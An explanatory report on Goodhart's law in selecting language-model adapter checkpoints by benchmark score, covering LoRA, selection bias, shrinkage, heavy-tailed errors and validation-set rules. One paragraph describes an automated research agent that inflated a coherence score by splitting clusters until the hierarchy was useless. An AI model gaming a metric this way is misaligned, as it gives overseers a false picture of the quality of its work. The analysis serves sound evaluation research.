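# Goodhart's law in choosing language model adapters by benchmark score

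## Adapters, checkpoints, benchmarks and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It is relevant to language models whenever a developer produces several versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Often those versions are adapters, small sets of trained weights that a developer adds to an existing model to change its behaviour while the model's own weights stay frozen. The benchmark used to choose between them covers only part of the behaviour the developer wants.

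### How a LoRA adapter works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the commonest kind of adapter, whose name is short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of matrices of weights. A layer takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W and passes on the result, Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the entries of W itself. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a second path beside it, so that the layer's output becomes

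Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B maps those to d numbers. The adapter's rank, r, limits how many independent directions the change to the layer can take. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. Training adjusts only A and B. They also scale BAx by a constant divided by r, which reduces the need to retune other settings when r changes. After training, the developer can add BA to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original, and can later subtract BA to swap in a different adapter.

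GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model in Hu and colleagues' paper, has layers 12,288 numbers wide, so a square matrix W of that width holds 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 weights. A rank-16 adapter for the same matrix holds 16 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 393,216, or about 0.26% as many. Hu and colleagues report that a rank of one or two can be enough at this width. They hypothesize that the change needed for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", however large the matrix.

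### Why there are so many candidates

A checkpoint is the adapter's weights saved at one point in training. Hu and colleagues cut the size of a GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using LoRA with a rank of 4 and adapting only two of the matrices in each attention block. Twenty LoRA checkpoints take 700 megabytes plus one shared copy of the base model, compared with 7 terabytes for 20 fully fine-tuned copies.

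So developers save checkpoints often. They also train more than once, because the learning rate, the rank, the mix of training examples and the random seed all affect the result. The checkpoints from all these runs make up the candidate pool. Much of the appeal of a benchmark score is that it ranks the pool in one pass, while reading hundreds of answers from every candidate is slow.

Data play three different roles in this process. Training data are the examples that set the values of A and B. The selection set consists of the items whose scores decide which checkpoint the developer keeps. The final test set consists of items that play no part in training or selection, and the developer scores them only after settling the choice. Scoring an adapter on selection items and scoring it on final test items look like the same activity, but a checkpoint that happened to do well on the selection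 items has a better chance of winning, and its luck stays in the winning score. Luck on the final test items had no influence on who won. A developer who picks a checkpoint by its score on a public benchmark and then reports that same score as the result has used one set of items for both jobs. (Test items can also find their way into the training data, a form of leakage.)

The running example in this report is invented. A developer trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter so that a language model can help with school mathematics. The developer does four training runs and saves five checkpoints from each, then scores all 20 on a public benchmark of 500 problems and keeps the best. Their accuracy on the benchmark is near 70%. Because the developer uses the 500 problems to choose a checkpoint, they are the selection set, and a final test set would need different problems.

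The benchmark in this example measures only part of what the developer wants. The developer wants correct answers reached by valid working, on problems new to the model, and wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests as the base model did. The scoring script only checks the final answer against a key. An adapter that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out gets full credit, and none of the 500 items tests refusals.

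### Goodhart's law

The law began as a remark about money. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that his research at the Bank of England, published in 1970, found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held and economic conditions such as interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, because a stable relationship would mean that interest rates alone could control the amount of money. The new policy appeared in 1971, and in 1972 and 1973 lending and the broad measure of money grew far faster than the relationship implied. Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of policy itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. At times some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed.

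The relationship for the narrow measure of money held up through the same years. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in other developed countries, where the relationship that broke down most clearly was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen to watch. He turned this into what he calls "a jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference, writing that when a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". Others usually quote a softer version, in which the regularity will "tend to" collapse.

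*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds that the law concerns real regularities, rather than flukes in the data, that depend heavily on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. Among models that nobody has tuned towards a particular mathematics benchmark, a higher score probably does go with better mathematics, which makes the benchmark useful. But that link arose when nobody was using the score to make decisions.

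The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about the spread of audit through British universities. She was reworking a sentence from Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996), "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Both sentences are blunter than Goodhart's and, taken literally, too strong. The 20 checkpoints in the running example may well differ in real ability, and if they do, the one with the top score is more likely to be good than one picked at random. The remaining question is how the link between score and ability weakens, and by how much.

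### Four ways the link can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give the standard taxonomy in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They suppose that someone who cannot observe the goal, G, keeps only the options whose value on a proxy measure, M, is above a threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when such optimisation causes the statistical relationship between M and G to collapse. Keeping the best of 20 checkpoints amounts to raising the threshold until only one passes. Selection pressure, meaning how strongly the score shapes the outcome, grows with the number of candidates and the number of rounds in which scores are used to make training choices.

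In the regressional variant the measure equals the goal plus random noise:

M = G + noise

A candidate with a very high M probably has both a high G and lucky noise, so its G will tend to fall short of its M. In the running example, the top-scoring checkpoint is partly a good checkpoint and partly one that happened to suit those 500 problems. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, "just use Bayes". The two remarks are compatible. Bayes' rule pulls each score back towards the average of the pool, which gives a better estimate of how good the winner is. But if all 20 scores are equally noisy, it pulls them all back in the same proportion, so the same checkpoint still ranks first.

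Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range of scores where the earlier relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Suppose that, among checkpoints scoring between 60% and 75%, higher accuracy comes with more valid working. A developer who trains much longer might reach 90% with an adapter that recognises common problem types and produces a likely answer with hardly any working. The developer could not have predicted this from the earlier checkpoints. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is sharp.

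In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how the correlation between a measure and a goal changes as the measure is optimised further. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Roughly, if a few rare candidates can score very high for reasons unrelated to the goal, a hard enough search will find them. This result concerns the limit of optimisation, and choosing among 20 checkpoints on a score capped at 100% is far from that limit. Still, it suggests that an adapter with one surprisingly high score deserves more suspicion than one slightly ahead of the rest.

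Causal Goodhart requires someone to act on the system as well as select from it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains pupils in test-taking, which raises their scores on two tests but weakens the correlation between those scores. Formatting can cause a similar problem when a developer trains an adapter. Before training, the model may lose marks because it writes its answer where the scoring script does not look for it. The developer adds training examples in the expected layout and accuracy rises, though the model is no better at mathematics. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that details as small as the spacing of text in a prompt can change a measured score considerably.

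The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals, though the adapter itself needs no goals. If the developer pays a contractor for every point gained on the benchmark, the contractor has a reason to collect training problems that resemble the benchmark's items as closely as possible, whether or not this helps pupils. Manheim and Garrabrant call the case with incentives a cobra effect, after the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

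*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. Goodhart's account supports the second objection, since the regularity he described broke because banks behaved differently under a new policy, which is closer to the causal and adversarial variants than to random noise. The regressional variant is still worth keeping in the list for someone choosing an adapter, because they can expect its effect in nearly every comparison.

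### Sampling noise and mismatch

The "noise" in the regressional formula runs together two errors that behave very differently when the developer collects more test items. It helps to take the mathematical part of the running example alone, and let G be the share of new problems that a checkpoint answers correctly with valid working. Its observed score is then

score = G + mismatch + sampling error

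Sampling error arises because the 500 problems are only some of those that could have been on the benchmark. If a checkpoint's true accuracy on such problems is p, the typical error with n randomly drawn problems is √(p(1 − p)/n), so quadrupling n halves it. At 70% accuracy, the error is about 2.0 percentage points with 500 problems and 0.2 points with 50,000. When a developer keeps the highest of 20 scores, this error also makes the selected checkpoint's gain look bigger than it is.

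Mismatch is the difference between accuracy on an endless supply of benchmark problems and what the developer wanted. Adding more items of the same kind reduces sampling error but not mismatch, and it can make the choice worse. Suppose the developer wants valid working, but the benchmark scores only final answers. Checkpoint P gets the right final answer on 72% of problems and shows valid working on 60%, while checkpoint Q gets 74% and 58%, so P is the better adapter for the developer's purpose. If the developer scores each checkpoint on its own random sample of 500 problems, Q scores higher than P about 76% of the time. With 5,000 problems each, that rises to about 99%.

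Q's extra two points of final-answer accuracy are real and would recur on fresh problems from the same source, so a final test set drawn from that source would confirm them. A gain that is repeatable on the benchmark but does not improve the intended behaviour is a benchmark-specific gain. The benchmark is an even worse measure of refusals, since two checkpoints could handle harmful requests completely differently and still score identically on any number of mathematics problems.

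Mismatch is not rare, even with carefully chosen benchmarks. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an automated research agent that was improving a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of clusters. The agent found that enlarging the codebook, the stock of codes that the clusters draw on, raised the coherence score by producing ever finer clusters. The deeper levels ended up with one item per cluster, which made the hierarchy useless. The team then limited the number of levels and added a third metric, for how usable the clusters were. Across 15 runs and more than 150 iterations, no result met all three usability criteria, and the team concluded that the conflict lay in the task and that further tuning would not remove it. This is only one system, and not a language model adapter, but it shows how little extra search helps when the measure is wrong. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*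 (2025) similarly reports that search engines tuned to a single ranking score may do worse on how often people click the results and how long they stay.

El Filali and Bedar borrow a question from Ofir Press, one of the researchers behind the coding benchmark SWE-bench, to judge a benchmark before anyone uses it for selection. They ask whether a system that solved the benchmark would make a person more productive. A multiple-choice medical question about a sore elbow fails this test, because patients don't give their doctors a list of answers to choose from. School mathematics problems do better, because pupils have to solve them, but a correct answer with faulty working is of little use to a pupil who wants to learn the method.

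Sometimes the benchmark is the deployed task, so there is no mismatch. For example, a company might adapt a model to route customer emails to one of twelve departments. It takes a random sample of recent emails, has staff label each with the right department, and measures the share that the adapter routes correctly. If that share is all the company cares about, the labels are right, and next month's emails resemble last month's, then G and true benchmark accuracy are the same quantity. The highest score can still overstate the chosen adapter's accuracy because of sampling error, but a larger sample reduces that error. The mismatch returns if customers start writing about a new product, or if the company decides that sending a legal complaint to the sales team is worse than sending a sales query to the lawyers.

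## How far picking the top score exaggerates the gain

We can calculate how much of the winner's lead is real in the running example of 20 checkpoints if we assume that the components of each score are normally distributed and independent of each other. The sizes of the components are invented, like the rest of the example. The calculation starts with equally good checkpoints, then adds real differences between them, and finally adds differences that affect only the benchmark score.

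### Twenty equally good checkpoints

If every checkpoint has a true accuracy of 70% on problems like the benchmark's, a score on 500 problems has a standard error of 2.05 percentage points.

Most of that error has no influence on who wins. All 20 checkpoints answer the same problems, so if the 500 happen to be hard ones, all 20 scores drop together. Suppose the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8. The part of the error that belongs to each checkpoint alone then has a standard deviation of

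2.05 × √(1 − 0.8) = 0.92 points

In this pool, a correlation of 0.8 means that two checkpoints disagree (one right, the other wrong) on about 42 of the 500 problems, so a developer can estimate the correlation by counting disagreements in the logs. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use item-by-item results in this way for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. They divide half the item-by-item variance of the difference between two candidates by the number of items. With 42 disagreements in 500, half the variance is 0.042, and √(0.042/500) again gives 0.92 points.

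The highest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages κ, which is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20. The top checkpoint therefore looks 0.92 × 1.87 = 1.7 points better than the average, although all 20 are equally good. Its apparent lead would be more than twice as large if each checkpoint had answered a separate set of 500 problems.

A common shortcut replaces κ with √(2 ln K), which is too high for small pools. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examines GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts and keeps those that score better. For nine candidates and 100 questions, the paper estimates the apparent gain from luck at about 3.8 points, which matches the shortcut, but its empirical estimate has a median of 2.6. The one rewrite that GEPA accepted had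 gained 0.8 points, less than would usually come from luck alone, and it lowered the score on the test questions by 6.2 points.

### When some checkpoints really are better

Now let the checkpoints' true accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. Their scores vary with a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.92²) = 1.36 points, and the top one leads the average by 1.87 × 1.36, or about 2.5 points. The real part of that lead is on average

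observed lead × s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true differences and e is that of each checkpoint's own noise. The fraction is 1/1.84, or 0.54, so about 1.4 of the 2.5 points are real. This is the Bayesian correction mentioned earlier, which statisticians call shrinkage. Breeders use the same formula: seed from the tallest plants tends to grow into plants that are taller than average but shorter than their parents.

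The developer is right to keep the top checkpoint, which is on average 1.4 points better than one picked at random, but reporting a gain of 2.5 points would exaggerate the improvement.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this mistake and showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and a standard error of 1, the expected disappointment (the estimate minus the true value) is 0.85. It falls as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the paper first reported. At a separation of one standard error, Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) raises it from 0.22 to 0.54, and the chance of picking the best option is 73%. At three standard errors, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the chance is 98%.

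Their remedy uses hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A paper with much the same content used it too a year later, according to a blog post by one of that paper's authors, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026). For the checkpoints, "hierarchical" means that the developer estimates the spread of the pool as well as the ability of each member. The simplest way to estimate the spread, s², is to subtract the noise variance, e², from the variance of the 20 observed scores.

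Hu and Tang tested the shrinkage formula on their rewritten instructions. They chose the best of four rewrites on a small set of items, then measured its lead again on different items. Across nine settings and sets of 8 to 256 items, the share of the lead that remained differed from the formula's prediction by 0.06 on average. With 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained. The formula overestimated this share where a few rewrites did disastrously badly, because a normal distribution makes such low scores very unlikely. Even so, in one run with 16 items, shrinkage brought the winners' average lead to within 0.6 points of the true value, compared with 5.0 points without it.

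Shrinkage corrects the reported number but doesn't make the choice any more certain. In the running example, the winner's true lead is about 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) also finds, on simulated leaderboards, that correcting the winner's score reduces the inflation but that models half a point apart remain hard to rank.

### When some checkpoints suit the benchmark better

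So far, we have treated true accuracy on the benchmark as identical to the intended behaviour. We now add a third component, benchmark-specific differences (from better formatting, for example), with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

The scores now vary with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5² + 0.92²) = 2.02 points, and the top one leads by 1.87 × 2.02, or about 3.8 points. Each component contributes to the lead in proportion to its variance. The intended behaviour has a variance of 1 out of a total of 4.09, so it accounts for about a quarter of the lead.

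| Pool of 20 checkpoints | Lead of the top score | Intended behaviour | Benchmark-specific | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, 500 problems | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| With true differences | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| With benchmark-specific differences too | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| The same pool, 5,000 problems | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

(All figures are in percentage points, and rounding means that one row does not add up exactly.)

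With ten times as many problems (last row), the noise nearly disappears, the intended part rises by a tenth of a point, and the benchmark-specific part rises slightly more.

A developer who sees only benchmark scores can't separate the first two components. If they apply the shrinkage formula, they will estimate s² as 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 and conclude that about 3.0 of the 3.8 points are real. That figure correctly forecasts the gain in benchmark accuracy, but it is more than three times the adapter's actual improvement for pupils.

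Choosing by benchmark score is still useful. A developer who could observe the intended behaviour directly would gain 1.87 points by choosing the best of the 20 checkpoints, and choosing by benchmark score achieves about half of that gain. But in about 15% of such pools, the checkpoint with the top score would be worse than the pool's average at the intended behaviour.

### Overfitting in model selection

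In this model, a bigger pool always helps a little. Choosing from 100 checkpoints instead of 20 raises κ from 1.87 to 2.51, so every part of the lead, including the intended part, grows by about a third. This holds only if the pool is complete before anyone looks at the scores.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each from a known source, so they could calculate the true error of any classifier. On each dataset they adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validation error, meaning its error on parts of the data held back from fitting. The cross-validation error fell throughout, but on average the true error fell for 30 to 40 steps and then slowly began to climb. The later steps fitted the settings to accidents of the sample and moved them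 away from their best values. Cawley and Talbot call this overfitting in model selection.

The exaggeration was worse when there were more settings to adjust. On 13 standard datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that has one scale setting for all its inputs with one that has a separate scale for each input. The second includes the first as a special case, so with the best settings it can't be less accurate. Yet it was significantly more accurate on only one of the 13. On the heart dataset, its error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version, even though it scored better on the criterion used to choose the settings.

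They also tested a procedure some researchers use, which is to choose settings once, using all the data, and then split the same data into training and test parts to estimate the error. This understated the error on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, with only two settings to choose. Several of these gaps were as large as the typical difference between competing methods.

Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance is at least as important for a selection criterion as being unbiased. In the running example, a scoring script that marked every checkpoint down by five points would be badly biased but would not change the ranking, because only errors that differ between checkpoints can do that.

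Cawley and Talbot's classifiers were far smaller than language models, and 64 examples is a very small dataset. Choosing among twenty checkpoints saved from four planned runs leaves much less room for this kind of overfitting. A developer who changes the rank, the learning rate and the training data after each look at the benchmark is closer to their experiment. The formula for the best of 20 does not cover this repeated feedback, which needs its own bounds.

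### When the top score carries no real gain

With a fixed pool and independent, normally distributed components, harder selection always yields some improvement in the intended behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this improvement can vanish if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

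Suppose one checkpoint is average for the pool in the intended behaviour and another is a point better. If the error in their scores is normal with a standard deviation of 2, the better checkpoint is about 12 times as likely to score 10 points above the pool average, because it needs an error of 9 points instead of 10. It is more than 1,000 times as likely to score 30 points above. If instead the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³, the better checkpoint is 1.37 times as likely to reach 10 points and only 1.11 times as likely to reach 30, so a higher score is weaker evidence that a checkpoint is better.

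Kwa and colleagues model the score as true value plus error and keep only options that score above a threshold. They prove that as the threshold rises without limit, the average true value of the options that pass returns to the average of the whole pool. They assume that the error is independent of the true value, that the true value has a finite mean, that the error meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and that the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's. If instead the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the options that pass grows without limit.

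The word "catastrophic" is a little strong for an adapter, since in this theorem the selected option is no better or worse than a random one.

A pool of 20 checkpoints can come close to this without taking a limit or assuming an unusual distribution. Suppose one checkpoint gains 10 points on the benchmark for a reason unrelated to its mathematical ability. It will have the top score more than 99% of the time, but its expected advantage in the intended behaviour is close to zero. If it were removed from the pool, the winner's expected advantage would be 0.9 points.

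Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so strictly it has no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about their own setting, and treat a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over a wide enough range. In the running example, a perfect score is 30 points above the pool average, or about 15 standard deviations, which leaves plenty of room for an extreme score.

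A small pool offers more protection. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses choosing the best of N answers by the score of a reward model, a model trained to predict how good an answer is. The same mathematics applies to choosing checkpoints. If the error is normally distributed, the quality of the chosen answer keeps improving as N grows. If the tail of the error distribution falls exponentially, quality levels off, and if the tail is heavy, quality eventually returns to the average. But a defect that affects one candidate in 1,000 will appear in only about 2% of pools of 20, compared with 63% of pools of 1,000. Rare errors are therefore a much greater risk for an automated search that produces thousands of adapters than for a developer with four training runs.

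El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a stricter rule of thumb for errors whose tail follows a power law. They suggest that if measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counter-productive. By the same rule, keeping one checkpoint out of 20 would require a correlation of about 0.999, far above the 0.49 in the running example. That weak correlation still delivered 0.9 points under normal errors, so the result depends heavily on the shape of the tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) is more reassuring about picking the best of n. For a class of distributions that includes moderately heavy tails but not power laws, it finds that the reward selection can reach grows only as a power of log n. This limits the exaggeration but doesn't guarantee a real gain.

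Kwa and colleagues found that the scores one reward model gave to 16,000 texts generated by a language model were approximately normal, so their tails were fairly light. Adapters' benchmark scores could be distributed differently, because a single formatting fix can raise a run's score by many points.

### When the components are not independent

The least believable assumption in the calculation is that the benchmark-specific component of a checkpoint's score is independent of its intended behaviour. A checkpoint trained longer on short final answers may score higher because it has stopped writing out its working. In that case, the same change raises the benchmark-specific component and makes the intended behaviour worse.

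Let a be the variance of the intended behaviour in the pool, b that of the benchmark-specific component, c the covariance of the two, and e² the noise variance. The winner's expected lead in the intended behaviour is

κ(a + c) / √(a + b + 2c + e²)

With c = 0, this gives the 0.9 points found earlier. If the correlation between the two components is −0.5, the real gain falls to 0.3 points. At −0.67 it reaches zero, and at −0.8 the winner is on average 0.3 points worse than a checkpoint picked at random. This decline is hard to detect from the scores. The top checkpoint still scores 3.0 points above the average at −0.5 and 2.4 points above it at −0.8. The 2.4-point lead is about the same as in the pool where more than half of the lead was real.

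The sign turns negative only because the benchmark-specific differences are larger than the intended ones. If a is greater than b, then a + c is positive whatever the correlation, and picking the top score always helps on average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) assumes that a is greater than b in its analysis of dependent normal variables. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that a negative covariance raises the average goal among candidates above a given high score. This is consistent with the figures above because they hold the score fixed and let the number of candidates grow as needed. A developer with 20 checkpoints has a fixed pool, where a negative covariance makes very high scores rarer. They also show that, among candidates above a rising threshold, the correlation between score and goal fades to zero even while the average goal keeps improving. Scores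 are therefore least informative about the top few checkpoints, which are the ones the developer is comparing.

Even if error and quality are uncorrelated, selection can also gain less when the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre candidates have any error. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates, and the gain from selection falls to zero in the limit. Gui and colleagues show that normally distributed errors can even make the chosen answer worse than a random one if the errors are largest where quality is lowest.

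*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when this starts to matter. It considers correct answers with a higher average score and wrong answers with a wider spread of scores, and puts the turning point at roughly

n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²))

Suppose a pool has sound checkpoints that score 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and checkpoints relying on shortcuts that score 68% on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The formula puts the turning point at about 7 of each kind, but it uses the same √(2 ln K) approximation that was too high for small pools. The exact expected maximum puts the turning point nearer 27. If the standard deviation of the shortcut checkpoints is 1.5 instead of 2, the turning point rises to thousands of each. A modest change in how much the shortcut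 checkpoints' scores vary therefore determines whether a pool of ordinary size is at risk.

Gui and colleagues looked for such reversals in existing collections of 32 answers per question, covering five tasks, four language models and a range of reward models. They found few, all in code generation.

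## Choosing a checkpoint with limited validation data

The developer in the running example could hold back 300 training problems as a validation set for choosing a checkpoint, and save the 500-problem benchmark for a single test at the end. That way, the developer doesn't choose a checkpoint and report its score on the same problems. Validation sets tend to be small because their problems need correct answers and can't be used for training. The checkpoint that scores highest on a small validation set may be no better than the final checkpoint from training.

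### Four selection rules

The traditional rule keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The developer takes a written reference solution for each problem and computes the probability that the checkpoint gives to each token (a word or part of a word), given the problem and the tokens before it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | problem, earlier tokens)

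where N is the number of tokens in all the reference solutions. This rule needs complete written solutions, but it is cheap to compute because a language model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once.

A developer can instead let each checkpoint write its own solutions and keep the checkpoint with the most correct final answers. This needs only an answer key, but it takes more computing because the model has to produce its tokens one after another, and testing 20 checkpoints on 300 problems requires 6,000 solutions.

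Checkpoint agreement uses the same generated solutions without an answer key. The developer finds the most common answer to each problem across all the checkpoints, then keeps the checkpoint that matches those answers most often. This works if the checkpoints make different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake on a problem, a checkpoint that answers it correctly gets no credit.

Keeping the last checkpoint takes no extra work and uses no validation data, but it relies on the developer having chosen a sensible training length in advance.

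### Why loss and answer quality can diverge

Loss measures how well a checkpoint predicts one particular text, but a correct solution can be written in many ways. Suppose a reference solution has 20 tokens, and an early checkpoint gives each of them a probability of 0.7, for an average loss of 0.36. A later checkpoint gives 19 of the tokens a probability of 0.9, but gives the other only 0.001 because it would word that step differently. Its loss is higher, at 0.45, even though it may be more likely to reach the right answer.

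Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024), in *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*, trained models to follow instructions on a few thousand examples written by GPT-4. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one, so they chose by performance on 100 held-out questions. They note that other teams had observed the same thing in 2022 and 2023. With only 100 questions, accuracy near 70%, and the error correlation assumed for the running example, the noise specific to each checkpoint would be about 2 points.

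More recent evidence is more favourable to validation loss. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares many training runs of two models, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. When the model, dataset and training method were the same, runs with lower validation loss tended to have higher judged quality in 14 of 16 groups. In the two exceptions, the eight runs all had similar losses, and the rank correlation was close to zero. Validation loss may therefore be good for distinguishing a good learning rate from a bad one, but much less useful for choosing between models with similar losses. Checkpoints saved a few dozen steps apart in the same run often have similar losses.

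### The experiment by Chang and colleagues

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared all four rules on the same training runs. Their main collection has 75 runs in 24 configurations (combinations of model, task and training set-up), usually with three random seeds each. The models are from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. One configuration is a full fine-tuning of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The others use LoRA, mostly at rank 8 and in two cases at rank 64.

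Each run trained on about 2,700 examples of mathematics or commonsense reasoning and lasted 249 to 756 steps. Saving a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end gave 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run. The choice of checkpoint apparently mattered, since the median gap between the best and worst checkpoint of a run was 3.5 points of test accuracy.

For mathematics, Chang and colleagues used the 60 runs, in 19 configurations, with complete records for every problem. They chose a checkpoint from each run using 32, 64, 128 or 256 validation examples, or the full set of just over 300, and averaged the results over 200 random orderings of those examples. They tested each chosen checkpoint on separate problems, either 1,319 from GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, or 500 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

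They then did 12 new LoRA runs on commonsense questions. They fixed the whole procedure before training and chose the checkpoints before scoring the 4,000 test questions. They also revisited 12 of the existing GSM8K runs with a larger validation set of 1,024 distinct problems.

The table shows differences in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Chang and colleagues calculated the intervals by randomly resampling the configurations 20,000 times.

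| Task and rule | Full validation set compared with 32 examples | Compared with lowest loss | Compared with last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Mathematics, agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Mathematics, loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
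| Commonsense, accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Commonsense, agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Commonsense, loss | +0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |
| Larger GSM8K set, accuracy | +0.40 (0.06 to 0.66) | +0.45 (−0.10 to 1.00) | +0.35 (−0.36 to 1.34) |
| Larger GSM8K set, agreement | +0.10 (−0.29 to 0.31) | +0.14 (−0.94 to 0.80) | +0.03 (−0.28 to 0.39) |
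| Larger GSM8K set, loss | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.12) | – | −0.10 (−0.97 to 1.36) |

### Does more validation data help?

More validation data helped the accuracy rule slightly in all three comparisons. In mathematics, a nearly tenfold increase in validation examples raised the chosen checkpoint's score by about a third of a point. Some of those examples were rewordings of the same question. When Chang and colleagues kept only one version of each, the improvement fell to 0.22 points, with an interval still above zero.

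With only 32 validation examples, choosing by accuracy gave a checkpoint that scored 0.31 points lower than the last one in mathematics (interval −0.71 to 0.06) and, by subtraction, about 0.8 points lower on the commonsense questions. Each answer changes validation accuracy by about 3 points, so one lucky answer can decide the choice. A developer with a validation set this small may do better to ignore it.

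The loss rule's results hardly changed with more mathematics examples. Even 32 solutions contain many tokens, so the loss is probably quite stable already, and the remaining error comes mostly from the mismatch between predicting a reference text and getting the answer right.

### Does a rule beat selection by loss?

In the mathematics and commonsense experiments, both rules based on generated answers clearly beat selection by loss. On the larger GSM8K set, the interval for the accuracy rule runs from −0.10 to 1.00, so the comparison is inconclusive.

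Most of the advantage over choosing by validation loss comes from how poorly that method performed. In mathematics, the lowest-loss checkpoint scored 0.70 points below the last one, so a rule that only matched the last checkpoint would still beat validation loss by 0.70 points. A paper that compares its new rule only with validation loss could therefore report an accurate gain that is no improvement for developers who already keep the last checkpoint.

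The result for loss also holds with fewer, more widely spaced checkpoints. When Chang and colleagues kept only every second, third or fourth checkpoint, plus the last, across the 75 runs, the lowest-loss checkpoint was still 0.84, 0.77 and 0.57 points worse than the last, respectively.

### Does a rule beat the last checkpoint?

No rule showed a clear overall gain over the last checkpoint, but this does not show that selection is useless. The mathematics interval for the accuracy rule, −0.33 to 0.35, makes a large average gain unlikely but is consistent with a small gain or loss. On the larger GSM8K set, the interval extends to 1.34 points, a gain many developers would welcome. Chang and colleagues treat intervals that include zero as inconclusive and do not claim that the rules are equivalent.

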